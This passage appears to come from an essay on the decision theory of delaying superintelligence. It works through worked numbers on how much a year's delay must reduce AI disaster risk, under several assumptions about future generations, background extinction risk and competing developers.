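| Value of a disaster | Gain that justifies a year's delay | Risk below which delay can't pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 percentage points | 1% |
| −1 | 0.4 percentage points | 0.5% |
| −10 | 0.07 percentage points | 0.09% |
| −100 | 0.008 percentage points | 0.01% |

It is best to stop waiting before the risk falls that low, because each further year removes only part of the remaining risk. If research still removes a tenth of that risk every year, someone who fears a future full of suffering, and so values a disaster at −100, should wait about 56 years, until the risk is about one in 1,800. That is much stricter than Bostrom's thresholds, but it still leaves some risk.

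Delay is easier to justify when future generations count. If a good future would last a billion years, and every year of it counts equally, a year's delay loses only a billionth of its value. Delay is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of a good future by just four in ten billion. Bostrom left this view for later work, but he noted in an earlier paper that it can justify very long delays.

Waiting has another drawback on this view, because something else could destroy civilisation first. If the chance of this is 0.1% a year, it would be as bad as an AI disaster, and superintelligence would remove the danger, then a year's delay has to add about 0.08 percentage points to the chance that AI goes well. Delay can't be worthwhile once the risk from AI is below 0.1%. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the same two dangers and was surprised by how easily an AI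 risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warned that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to gamble even more, which is a good reason not to let them decide alone.

All these calculations assume that everyone waits. Suppose only one careful developer waits for a year, and there is a 30% chance that a careless rival launches first, with only a 60% chance of a good outcome. If the good outcome arrives a year late whoever launches first, waiting is worthwhile only if it raises the careful developer's own chance of a good outcome from 80% to about 89%. An agreement that cut the rival's chance of launching first to 5% would lower the required chance to about 81.5%.
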